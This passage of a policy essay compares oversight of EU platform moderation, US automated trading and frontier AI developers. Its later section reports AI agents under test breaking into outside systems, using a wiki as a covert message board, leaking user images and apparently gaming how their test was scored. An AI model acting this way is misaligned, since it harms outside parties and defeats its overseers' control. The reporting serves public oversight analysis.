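X had the worst record. It submitted about 220,000 entries, nearly all labelled as synthetic media, and said it had moderated practically all of the content without automation on the day it appeared. Trujillo and colleagues call this implausible. X submitted almost nothing for the first 56 days, and afterwards its entries arrived a median of 31 days after the decision, although the Act requires them "without undue delay". TikTok's median delay was nearly 18 days, while Snapchat and LinkedIn had practically none.

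Uniform entries are a less obvious problem. Pinterest put all its content in the category "other". Facebook and Instagram describe extensive automated moderation in their reports, but marked none of the decisions in their 237 million entries as fully automated. The official automated share therefore depends partly on how each company fills in the form, and the true share may well be higher than 43%.

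YouTube reported that its software for moderating users' posts was 98.9% accurate but had a *recall*, the share of rule-breaking posts it finds, of only 0.15%. Both figures can be true if few posts break the rules. If 10,800 posts in a million do, software that finds 16 of them and passes nearly everything else is right 98.9% of the time. YouTube may have entered the wrong number, but a regulator who read only the accuracy figure would have no reason to investigate.

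Some of these faults date from the database's first 100 days. *The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) examined 353 million entries from the same eight platforms in that period. X was already reporting only illegal content, and its entries were already inconsistent with its own account of how much it automated. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) found that platforms mostly cited their terms of service without naming the provision a user had broken, so users and researchers had to guess which one it was.

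Carelessness explains at least some of this. X ranked last of the eight platforms for its database entries but joint first for its reports, and Trujillo and colleagues take this as a sign that separate teams prepare them. They recommend that software check each report against the Commission's template before publication. The Commission could also automatically compare every report with the database, which would have exposed X's 20 million missing entries immediately.

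### The case against X

Researchers who want to see actual posts need data from the platform, and access to data was part of the first case under the Act that ended in a fine. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) fined X €120 million. The Act began to apply to X on 28 August 2023. The Commission opened formal proceedings on 18 December 2023, sent X its preliminary findings on 12 July 2024 and, after hearing X's defence, adopted the decision on 5 December 2025.

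The Commission found three breaches. X, formerly Twitter, sold the blue checkmark it had previously given to accounts it had verified, so users could mistake an impostor for the real person. Its public archive of advertisements was hard to search and unreliable. It also obstructed researchers entitled to study public posts, by rejecting applicants on narrow grounds and forbidding them to collect posts with their own software. Brussels Signal's *Musk’s X to challenge €120 million DSA fine in top European court* (2026) puts the three parts of the fine at about €45 million, €35 million and €40 million respectively.

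The case took 718 days from opening to penalty. At the rate X reported for late 2025, the company would have taken about 81 million moderation measures on its own initiative in that time. None of the three breaches concerned those measures. The Commission had opened a fourth case, about illegal content and the manipulation of information, on the same day as this one, but the December decision did not cover it.

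The remedy takes longer still. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to improve the archive and give eligible researchers free access, and allowed six months to carry it out (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). A researcher who was entitled to data in August 2023 may therefore have to wait until January 2027. X's owners have asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision, and the case was still pending in late September 2026.

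Some of the time spent on an investigation protects the accused. In *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (EUR-Lex, 2026), X.AI Holdings, one of the companies the Commission held responsible, argues that the Commission relied on evidence it had not disclosed, withheld part of the file, and wrongly treated the whole group, including Elon Musk, as the provider of X. A faster investigation would have strengthened these complaints. The two years spent on the advertising archive are harder to explain, since anyone could test whether its search function worked.

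X may not remain a special case. The European Commission (2026) announced in November that it had preliminarily found TikTok in breach of the Act. If the rest of that case takes as long as it did for X, a final decision will come in spring 2028.

### Auditors whom the platform pays

An independent auditor will check whether X has kept its promises, and X must carry out any recommendations. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, gave its opinion on the plan in June 2026. It thought the audit measures were insufficient, and that the whole plan was insufficient as a result. The Commission accepted the plan anyway, after clarifying several points that X must consider.

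The yearly audits raise the same doubt. The platform chooses the audit firm and pays its fee, so Laux's worry about auditors who hope for another contract applies here. The Act forbids fees that depend on the result and excludes firms that have recently sold the platform other services connected with what they audit. These rules deal with the cruder conflicts of interest, but the platform still decides whether to hire the firm again. A regulator could make that decision instead, at the platform's expense.

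An audit also doesn't settle whether a platform has complied. In the X case, the dispute over the company's advertising archive included a disagreement with the Commission about an independent audit's conclusions, and the Commission had to examine the archive itself. Audits are probably most useful for showing regulators where to look.

Risk assessments have a similar weakness because the platform writes them. X's first one was due when the Act began to apply, and X submitted it two weeks late. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, including children. Grok produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). The Act requires a platform to assess a new feature before launch if it is likely to have a critical effect on such risks, and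 this seems a very clear case. Vergnolle argues that these duties should have helped to prevent the scandal, and treats the Commission's investigation as a test of whether it can enforce them. The EU has since banned AI tools that make such images. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule or only had to enforce its existing ones, and the delays in the X case support the latter.

### Is it censorship?

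American officials make the opposite objection, that the Act gives the Commission too much power over speech. *The Foreign Censorship Threat Part II* (2026), a staff report of the House Judiciary Committee, accuses the Commission of using the DSA as a weapon and says the committee is investigating how foreign laws lead companies to censor speech in the United States. X argues in court that the Commission's reading of the rule on deceptive design defeats the Act's aim of promoting free speech. In September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X's case, complaining of "regulatory overreach" against American companies (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026).

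Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, replied that the EU has a "sovereign right" to make laws that protect its citizens. He said the Commission enforces them objectively and has plenty of evidence. The Commission also points out that 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' own terms, rather than removing content that someone had reported as illegal.

The fine against X is a poor example of censorship. X could meet all three demands without deleting a post, and two of them would let the public see more of what happens on the platform. The 99% figure offers limited reassurance because a company worried about a fine can tighten its own terms, and every resulting removal will count as the company's own choice.

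An earlier report by the House Judiciary Committee (2025) objected that the dispute bodies must be independent of the platforms but not of the regulators who certify them. In the disputes where Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, saw the content, it said about 1,300 times that a platform should have acted on a post it had left up, and about 300 times that a platform should not have removed one. That ratio mostly reflects who brought disputes, and the Centre was applying the platforms' own rules. Most of its default decisions, which automatically favoured the user, went to people who wanted an account or a post restored.

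The objection is strongest against the duty to reduce systemic risks. In September 2023 the Commission asked X in writing about its effect on "civic discourse and electoral processes". Nobody can say exactly how much heated or misleading talk a platform may carry before it endangers civic discourse, and a company facing a fine of 6% of its revenue has reason to remove too much. A court can correct the Commission, but only if a platform challenges its decision.

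People could judge the danger better if they saw the Commission's reasoning early. Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, writes that the Commission presumes against disclosing the evidence it collects. The Commission says it publishes every decision after checking the text for confidential information. In X's case that check took more than five months, and Europeans first got to read the decision when the US House Judiciary Committee put it online in January 2026.

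## Automated trading and the American market regulator

On American stock exchanges, software places and cancels orders within thousandths of a second. A response that took 718 days, as the European Commission's did with X, would be far too slow to contain a fault. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whose members the president appoints and the Senate confirms, supervises the share and options markets. After a crash in 2010, it approved automatic limits that stop trading without anyone judging individual trades. It also required the exchanges to build a single record of every order, a project that took fourteen years.

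### 6 May 2010, from 2:32 to 3:00

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The E-mini trades on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), under a separate regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Staff at the two regulators took almost five months to reconstruct about half an hour of trading, and published a joint report on 30 September.

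| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A fund manager starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, who have bought many of the contracts, start selling them, and the price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | These traders pass contracts rapidly among themselves, trading 27,000 but adding only about 200 to their holdings |
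| 2:45:28 | CME's software pauses trading in the E-mini for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and begins to recover |
| 2:45 to 3:00 | Buyers disappear from the market in many individual shares |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are trading near their earlier prices again |

WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the selling program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program would aim to sell 900 in the next. If they then panicked and passed the same contracts back and forth until volume reached 40,000, it would aim to sell 3,600, even though no new buyers had appeared. The rule depended on heavy trading being a sign of willing buyers, which it usually is but was not that afternoon.

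Many firms' software stopped trading shares when prices moved too far, and some firms withdrew from the market altogether. The orders that remained included "stub quotes", which were offers to buy at a cent or sell at $100,000 that nobody had expected to be used. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture, which normally traded at about $40, briefly sold for one cent. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40, and the exchanges cancelled them after the market closed.

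### The dispute over the cause

*Waddell is Mystery Trader in Market Plunge*, a Little Green Footballs repost of a Reuters story, named the seller as Waddell & Reed, a money manager. The joint report gave the firm's selling program a central role in the plunge. CME objected that the order was a legitimate hedge and that more than half of it went through while the market was rising. The report's figures fit that timing, since the program had sold only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by the five-second pause. Those 35,000 may still have been enough to start the fall in a nervous market.

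In his statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that there was "no one culprit". He pointed to bad economic news from Europe and a shortage of buyers that had developed before the worst of the fall.

In 2015, five years after the crash, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with *spoofing*, which means misleading other traders by placing orders that one intends to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year. The authorities said he had contributed to the crash, but he had switched off his program shortly before the steepest fall, so his share of the blame is hard to measure.

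Regulators acted before there was an agreed explanation for the plunge. A Senate subcommittee was already questioning them on 20 May (Senate Banking Committee, *Examining the Causes and Implications of the May 6, 2010, Market Plunge*, 2010), and exchanges began testing new trading halts in June. A halt can limit the damage from a sudden fall whether a badly executed hedge, a spoofer or bad news started it.

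### Price bands, halts and checks on orders

The five-second pause on CME was an early example of such a control. Exchanges now apply similar controls to individual shares under a plan that the SEC approved in 2012. Software sets a band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes. For most of the day, the band for a large company's shares extends 5% in each direction.

If the average is $40, nobody can trade the share below $38 or above $42. Suppose a wave of selling pushes the lowest offer down to $38. If any shares are still on offer at that price 15 seconds later, trading in the share stops for five minutes. This gives people time to look for a mistake or decide that the price is a bargain. An auction then sets a new price, without anyone having to decide whether the sellers were right.

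Under another rule, all share trading normally stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close. It stops again at 13%, and at 20% the market closes for the day. The SEC also had exchanges ban stub quotes, placeholder quotes that had let shares trade for a cent.

These limits respond to prices, which move only after orders have reached the market. The *market access rule*, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to check each order automatically before sending it. The broker's software must reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, and those that look like errors because of their price, size or repetition. The broker must also review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

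### Knight Capital's forgotten program

The market access rule was already in force on 1 August 2012, when the broker Knight Capital lost about $460 million in 45 minutes. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*, Knight had updated the software that sent its customers' orders to exchanges, but a technician missed one of eight servers. That server still held a program the firm had stopped using in 2003, and the update reused the signal that had once switched that program on.

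The old program was meant to split a large order into small ones and stop once it had bought or sold enough shares. During earlier work, Knight had moved the code that counted those shares. So when 212 small customer orders reached the server, the program kept sending new orders to the market after the customer orders had been filled. It made more than four million trades in 154 stocks.

Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error. The emails were not designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Staff later tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which made those servers run the old program too.

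The halts then in force gave little protection, because most of the 154 stocks did not move sharply enough to trigger one. A limit on Knight's own holdings would have worked much better. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the mistaken trades, but had not connected it to any software that could block orders. The firm ended up having bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others, so the unwanted positions grew at an average of

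$6.65 billion / 2,700 seconds ≈ $2.5 million a second.

A working limit could have stopped the program within about a second, with no need to know why it was buying.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The penalty equalled little more than a minute's worth of the losses that had already nearly destroyed the firm. The order probably mattered more for what other brokers could learn from it. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale, lists the ability to halt a system when it behaves abnormally as one of the necessary controls. European rules are more explicit, requiring trading firms to have a "kill" function that cancels all their outstanding orders at once.

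### Did the controls help?

On 24 August 2015, after a sharp fall in Chinese shares, American share prices dropped steeply when the market opened. The SEC's staff later counted 1,278 trading halts in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. About a fifth of exchange-traded funds and similar products fell by 20% or more, compared with about one in twenty company shares. An exchange-traded fund holds a basket of shares, and professional traders keep its price close to the basket's value by buying one and selling the other. With many shares halted or not yet open, these traders could not tell what a basket was worth, so some stopped trading.

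The halts prevented one-cent trades in individual shares but added to the confusion about funds. Some halts interrupted recoveries, because a price that had fallen too far could hit the top of its new band as it rose. The exchanges later changed how they calculate bands at the opening and how trading resumes after a halt.

The market-wide halt had a better test in March 2020, when fears about Covid-19 triggered it on four days. Trading resumed in an orderly way each time, although nobody can know what would have happened without a pause. China's halt worked much less well in January 2016. It closed the market for the day after a 7% fall, and investors may have rushed to sell before prices reached that limit. The authorities dropped the system after four trading days.

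DWW's *sec issues flash crash report*, written by a law firm soon after the 2010 crash, noted doubts that five-minute pauses would be enough when so many computers trade across connected markets. The events of August 2015 partly justified those doubts. Trading halts need careful design and revision, and a badly chosen threshold can make a fall worse.

Evidence about checks on orders is harder to find because a blocked order does not affect prices, but their effect can be measured unusually clearly in one British case. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. According to Britain's financial regulators, the bank's software blocked $255 billion and sent the rest to a selling algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. The checks and the cancellation stopped more than 99% of the mistaken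 order, but the sale still disturbed European markets. The trader had been able to dismiss a pop-up warning without reading all of it, which is a good reason to make the most important limits impossible to dismiss.

### A record of every order

The SEC proposed the Consolidated Audit Trail on 26 May 2010, twenty days after the crash. Trading halts can stop damage as it happens, but regulators also need to know who caused it. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), regulators previously had to combine several data sources, which was slow and prone to error.

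The SEC adopted the rule in 2012 and approved the exchanges' plan in 2016. Brokers began reporting in stages in 2020, and the exchanges declared the system complete on 15 July 2024, just over fourteen years after the proposal. Exchange operators can change their trading software many times in that period.

The database covers shares and listed options. Exchanges and brokers report when a customer's order arrives, where it goes next, and whether anyone changes, cancels or carries it out. Each report includes an identifier, which the system uses to link the reports and reconstruct the order's whole history.

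Suppose a trader wants to buy a share at $19.95 when its price is $20. She places large sell orders through one broker, hoping that others will expect the price to fall and lower their own prices. She then buys at $19.95 through a second broker and cancels the sell orders. An older system, still in use, records only completed trades, so it would show an ordinary purchase. The audit trail also shows the cancelled orders, and a coded customer number connects her activity at both brokers. If the pattern looks suspicious, investigators can ask the brokers for her name.

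The volume of data has grown far beyond the forecast.

| | Forecast in 2016 | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Records a year | 14.6 trillion | 154 trillion (2024) |
| Records a trading day | 58 billion | about 611 billion (2024) |
| Annual cost | $55.8 million | $248 million (first 2025 budget) |
| Cost per million records | $3.82 | about $1.61 |

The last figure assumes that volume in 2025 matched 2024. The total cost was more than four times the forecast, but the cost per record had fallen by more than half. By this measure, the system is expensive, as critics say, but not mainly wasteful. Even the EU's database of platform decisions is far smaller.

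The audit trail still does not cover futures, the market where the 2010 crash began, so neither the 75,000 contracts nor Sarao's false orders would have appeared in it. Investigators would also need records from the futures exchange, which the CFTC oversees. Brokers have until the next morning to report their orders, so regulators cannot use the audit trail to stop a crash in progress.

### Brokers pay without a vote

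The exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokers' self-regulatory body, jointly own the database and govern it through a committee on which each has one vote. Many exchanges belong to the same few companies, and FINRA complained in 2025 that four such groups controlled 21 of the 27 votes. Brokers have only an advisory role, and a 2022 court ruling prevents the SEC from giving them a vote.

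Brokers pay two-thirds of the fee on each trade, split equally between the buyer's broker and the seller's, and the exchange or FINRA pays the rest. An earlier version of the fee let exchanges pass their third on to brokers. The American Securities Association, which represents regional financial firms, challenged it in court, and in July 2025 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the SEC's approval. The judges said the SEC had not properly considered the effect of letting exchanges pass on all their costs and had relied on an outdated economic analysis.

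The exchanges proposed another plan that September, which barred new fees to pass on their share of the audit trail's costs, according to PolicyRisk's *Exchanges Overhaul Costs for Trade Audit Trail* (2025). In March 2026 the SEC approved a temporary version that lets the exchanges bill brokers only until the end of March 2028. The association sued again within days.

The brokers' complaint deserves sympathy, because a committee that can pass most of its costs on to others has less reason to economise. The SEC has since pressed the exchanges to save money. It relaxed some requirements in September 2025 and approved more cuts and a spending cap in March 2026. The 2026 budget came to about $156 million. In an SEC press release (2026), chairman Paul Atkins called the March measures "a step in the right direction".

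### What a regulator may know about an investor

Privacy critics object that the government was collecting records on millions of people it did not suspect of anything, and that a hacker could steal them all at once. The original plan would have included names, addresses, dates of birth and Social Security numbers. The SEC stopped requiring Social Security numbers, account numbers and full dates of birth in 2020, and Americans' names, addresses and years of birth in February 2025. In January 2026 it made these changes permanent and allowed the exchanges to delete the personal data they had already collected. A separate lawsuit in Texas challenges the SEC's authority to require the database at all.

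This seems a good compromise. Investigators can still follow one trader across several brokers, and they need a name only after they have found something worth investigating. This slows their work somewhat, but someone who stole the data would get trading patterns without names.

Some critics want to go further. Randall (2026), in *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT*, reports that the American Securities Association used an internal investigation into leaked SEC case files to argue for removing retail investors' identifiers. If that included the coded customer numbers, the trader in the example would look like two unrelated people. The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association, a larger trade group, makes the more practical suggestion of stronger security for the people who use the database and one secure system through which regulators could request the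 identities behind suspicious trades (SIFMA, 2026).

### Moving the database into government

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the audit trail. Exchanges and brokers would report much the same data directly to the SEC or a contractor, and Congress would fund the system through the SEC's budget. Randall (2026) reports in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* that the plan is meant to cut operating costs by more than $100 million a year. Atkins had earlier said these costs had "ballooned beyond belief".

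Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that exchanges, FINRA and large trading firms had supported having Congress fund the trade database. Nasdaq and Cboe, which run exchanges and police trading on them, also want equal access to the data. The public can comment on the proposal until 25 January 2027, so the exchanges still own and run the database.

The proposal would make it much clearer who answers for the system. Members of Congress could ask one chairman, rather than a committee of competing exchanges, why the system costs so much. It would also give the overseer its own supply of facts, which Weber thought parliaments lacked. But Congress could weaken supervision without debating it, by approving too little money. Roland (2026), in *US SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says*, reported in August that the SEC would assess whether it had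 enough resources for the job. Because the SEC recovers its budget through fees on share sales, Congress could fund the system properly at little net cost to taxpayers.

### Could a welfare agency have a trading halt?

Stock prices are public and change every second, which makes them a convenient warning signal. Other automated decisions have no price, but many produce rates and totals that software could monitor. For example, an agency could automatically pause new debts if their weekly number rose 50% above the previous year's average. Robodebt's volume grew about fiftyfold, so even a much higher threshold would have stopped it.

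Such a threshold would have done little to help Dutch parents, because the tax authority applied its all-or-nothing rule steadily for years. Halts respond only to sudden changes, so they miss an injustice that was there from the beginning. They can usefully supplement random sampling but cannot replace it.

Pausing a welfare system can also do more harm than pausing trading, because a family waiting for housing benefit may lose its home, while an investor can usually wait five minutes. A welfare agency should therefore pause refusals and debt collection but continue paying people. It could also adopt a limit like the one Knight failed to connect, which would block a system from raising more than a set total of debts until officials had examined a sample.

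Automated systems are harder to oversee in policing than in trading because their results are harder to measure and their mistakes harder to undo. A night wrongly spent in a cell can't be reversed the way an exchange can cancel a mistaken trade the same evening. Recorded crime also depends partly on where officers look, so a system that keeps sending them to one district may appear to be right because they keep finding offences there. Checks before anyone acts on a prediction therefore matter more in policing than a halt afterwards.

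General-purpose AI has no standard unit of activity, like a trading order, that every company could report in the same format. One conversation may involve a recipe and the next a medical decision, and a bad answer may do harm months later, where the developer cannot see it. A developer can still build a way to stop its own system, as a broker must, but deciding what should trigger it automatically is much harder.

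A common record would be easier to extend to public agencies. For each benefit claim, it could link the application, the data the software used, the software's result, any change by an official and the outcome of any appeal. An inspector could then draw a sample directly, perhaps with AI to help read the files. Even with a hundred entries per decision, the hypothetical benefits agency would produce fewer entries in a year than 0.01 per cent of those the audit trail receives in a day. Privacy would be a greater obstacle than size, since benefit files contain details of illness and family life. Coded identities would help there too.

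Government agencies may have less reason than brokers to want these safeguards. Knight lost $460 million through its own mistakes, so every broker could see the value of a working off switch. When an agency wrongly charges someone a welfare debt, the government takes in money, at least until a court orders it to return the money, so someone outside the agency should have the power to stop the system.

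## Frontier AI developers and American government

No American agency has records that let it follow what happens inside the companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models. The SEC, by comparison, can follow a share order through every broker that handled it. Frontier developers choose which dangers to test for, keep the logs and usually find out first when a test goes wrong. As of December 2026, no federal statute requires them to show a model to anyone before release. Overseers depend on state disclosure laws, voluntary federal arrangements, and lawsuits after the event.

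Random sampling works well for benefit refusals but helps much less here, because the main worry is a rare event with very large consequences. If a model did something dangerous in one conversation out of ten million, an inspector would have to read about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Evaluators therefore try to provoke the behaviour, for example by asking for help with a weapon or giving the model a chance to leave its test environment. They can do this properly only if the developer gives them access to the model and tells them what its own staff have found.

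### State laws and the definition of an incident

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days and face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties but requires incident reports within 72 hours. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, although the federal government has opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI.

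Journalists and legislators can compare a company's conduct with the promises in its published framework. But the company writes the framework, and neither law provides for state inspectors to test the models.

State laws also limit reporting to events that fit a definition. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares these laws with a federal draft of June 2026. Under the state laws, a catastrophic risk must involve a single incident, usually one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Sixty deaths in separate cases over a year would not count. For an incident to be reportable, the state laws mostly require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, though they also cover a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. The federal draft drops the requirement of actual harm but does not cover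 such deception.

A break-in that injures nobody and destroys nothing could go unreported in California, even though such a near miss may be the best warning available.

### Thirty days, if the company agrees

In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The review is voluntary, and the government gained no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*).

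The review may be less optional in practice. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) remark in *The strongest AI bills yet*, which discusses the bills now before Congress, that a legal requirement for approval would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If companies already treat the review as permission, the government has something close to a licensing power without the published standards and right of appeal that a statute could provide.

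Outsiders know little about how the testing works. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, describes a lawsuit against federal agencies and criticism from the group Protect Democracy, amid fears that a safety review could hide manipulation or corruption. Those fears are reasonable even without proof of wrongdoing, because a government that reviews models in secret could rush a friendly company through and keep a critical one waiting, and voters would have no way to tell.

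The Commerce Department has an independent testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials at the centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The president is elected, so this does not break the chain of delegation, but it makes the centre's findings less useful to Congress and the courts, which need to know whether the evaluators would have reported the same findings without White House involvement.

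### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

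The Accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force in early December. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) describes what each company has now agreed to.

| By | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engaged an outside auditor, and published a dated plan for its technical controls |
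| End of January 2027 | Adopted basic in-house standards for those controls, and tried to convene independent board members to check that it is complying |

These are useful steps, and if the companies keep to the dates, they will have taken most of them within about four months of signing. But as Stan points out, a company can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract with an auditor on 31 December, because nothing fixes when the auditor must finish. The standards are internal, and the committee that reviews compliance is part of the company's own board, so in Bovens's terms, the forum that receives the account is inside the organisation that gives it.

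A public promise can still carry some legal weight. A company that tells investors and customers it has an independent auditor, and then ignores the auditor, may have misled them. The White House has also considered giving the framework legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Until it does, a company that misses a deadline risks embarrassment and the president's displeasure, which may matter more but depends on who is president.

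### Who learned what after July

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By 23 July, members of the House had responded by unveiling a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In August, the independent evaluator METR published a short investigation concluding that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how their test was scored. The evidence for this was in the agents' recorded reasoning, so Congress could not have worked it out from a press report.

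Most of the other disclosures came from the developers themselves, and LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* lists several. OpenAI admitted that its agents had also taken over a German wiki to use as a covert message board, leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users and entered a nonpublic Medicare portal run by the Australian government. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during testing. Google said that its Gemini models had hacked three companies in May.

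The Google cases and an OpenAI incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software to programmers, came two months before the July break-in at Hugging Face. The Australian breach followed in June. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the RubyGems and Australian incidents came to light only later. OpenAI did not report the first to the EU's AI Office and has not said whether it reported the second. A regulator that had known about all of these by the end of June would have had good reason to ask every developer how well it isolated its test systems. Nobody can say whether that would have prevented the break-in, but no regulator was in a position to try.

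California sued OpenAI on 16 November, about four months after the break-in. The Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) reports the state's central allegation, that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The allegation is unproven, but the earlier incidents bear on whether the attack was foreseeable, because a company that has seen a model leave its test environment in May has more reason to expect it in July.

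Unlike California's disclosure law, a lawsuit lets the state's lawyers demand internal documents and question staff under oath, much as Weber wanted parliamentary committees to do. But the court will examine past conduct, and the parties may settle before much of the evidence becomes public, as happened in the British visa case.

Courts also can't handle the likely number of incidents. LawAI cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models did things outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most are probably minor, but someone has to identify the serious ones, and at present the developers do most of that work.

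### Three bills

Congress has considered many AI bills but passed none of them. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. There are now three competing proposals to regulate frontier developers. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and has since revised it. Senator Adam Schiff, also a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act in early December. The SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and one Republican, is still a discussion draft.

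All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. The table follows the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What they examine | Advanced models, under the regulator's evaluation rules | Advanced models, before release | Models before internal or external use |
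| Approval before release | No | Yes, a licence | No licence, but models must meet government standards |
| Who can stop a model | The government | The government, including by refusing approval | The commerce secretary |
| When powers begin | Evaluations need the new regulator first | Evaluations need the new regulator first | Emergency orders almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |

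The row on what inspectors examine may be the most important. The July incident happened during a test, so a licence required only for release would not have covered it. The SAFE AI Act comes closer to covering such incidents, because government evaluators would test a model before the developer used it internally and would already be on site when something went wrong. A company could still argue that an early experiment is not yet internal use, and the final text would have to settle that.

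The original July text of Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives auditors a broad scope, with one definition covering a developer's safety framework, its governance, and how it monitors risks and responds to those it detects. This is wider than testing a model, since an auditor could ask why nobody acted on a warning. But an auditor who reads policies without running tests may establish only that the company has good policies.

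Coverage is another weak point. *FRONTIER Act section by section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. This threshold is easy to check, but a developer that learned to build an equally capable model with a tenth of the computation would fall outside the law, even though its model would be no safer. Congress would do better to let the regulator lower the threshold or add a capability test.

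The revised FRONTIER Act also no longer overrides stronger state laws, although industry wanted it to. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the July version would have taken precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version, though Trahan is still talking to him. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act present the freedom it leaves states as a strength. In Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs calls their proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", and her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy, welcomes that it lets Utah set its own safeguards.

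The SAFE AI Act would also let the regulator require a company to set and respect limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. None of the oversight schemes described so far includes such a power, which could slow a company down until the regulator catches up, whereas most reforms try to make the overseer faster.

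The bill's timetable fits badly with that ambition. If it became law on 1 March 2027, most of it would not apply until September 2028. The emergency orders help, but for those 18 months the commerce secretary would have to issue them without the inspectors who are supposed to say when an order is necessary.

### What the European Commission can already demand

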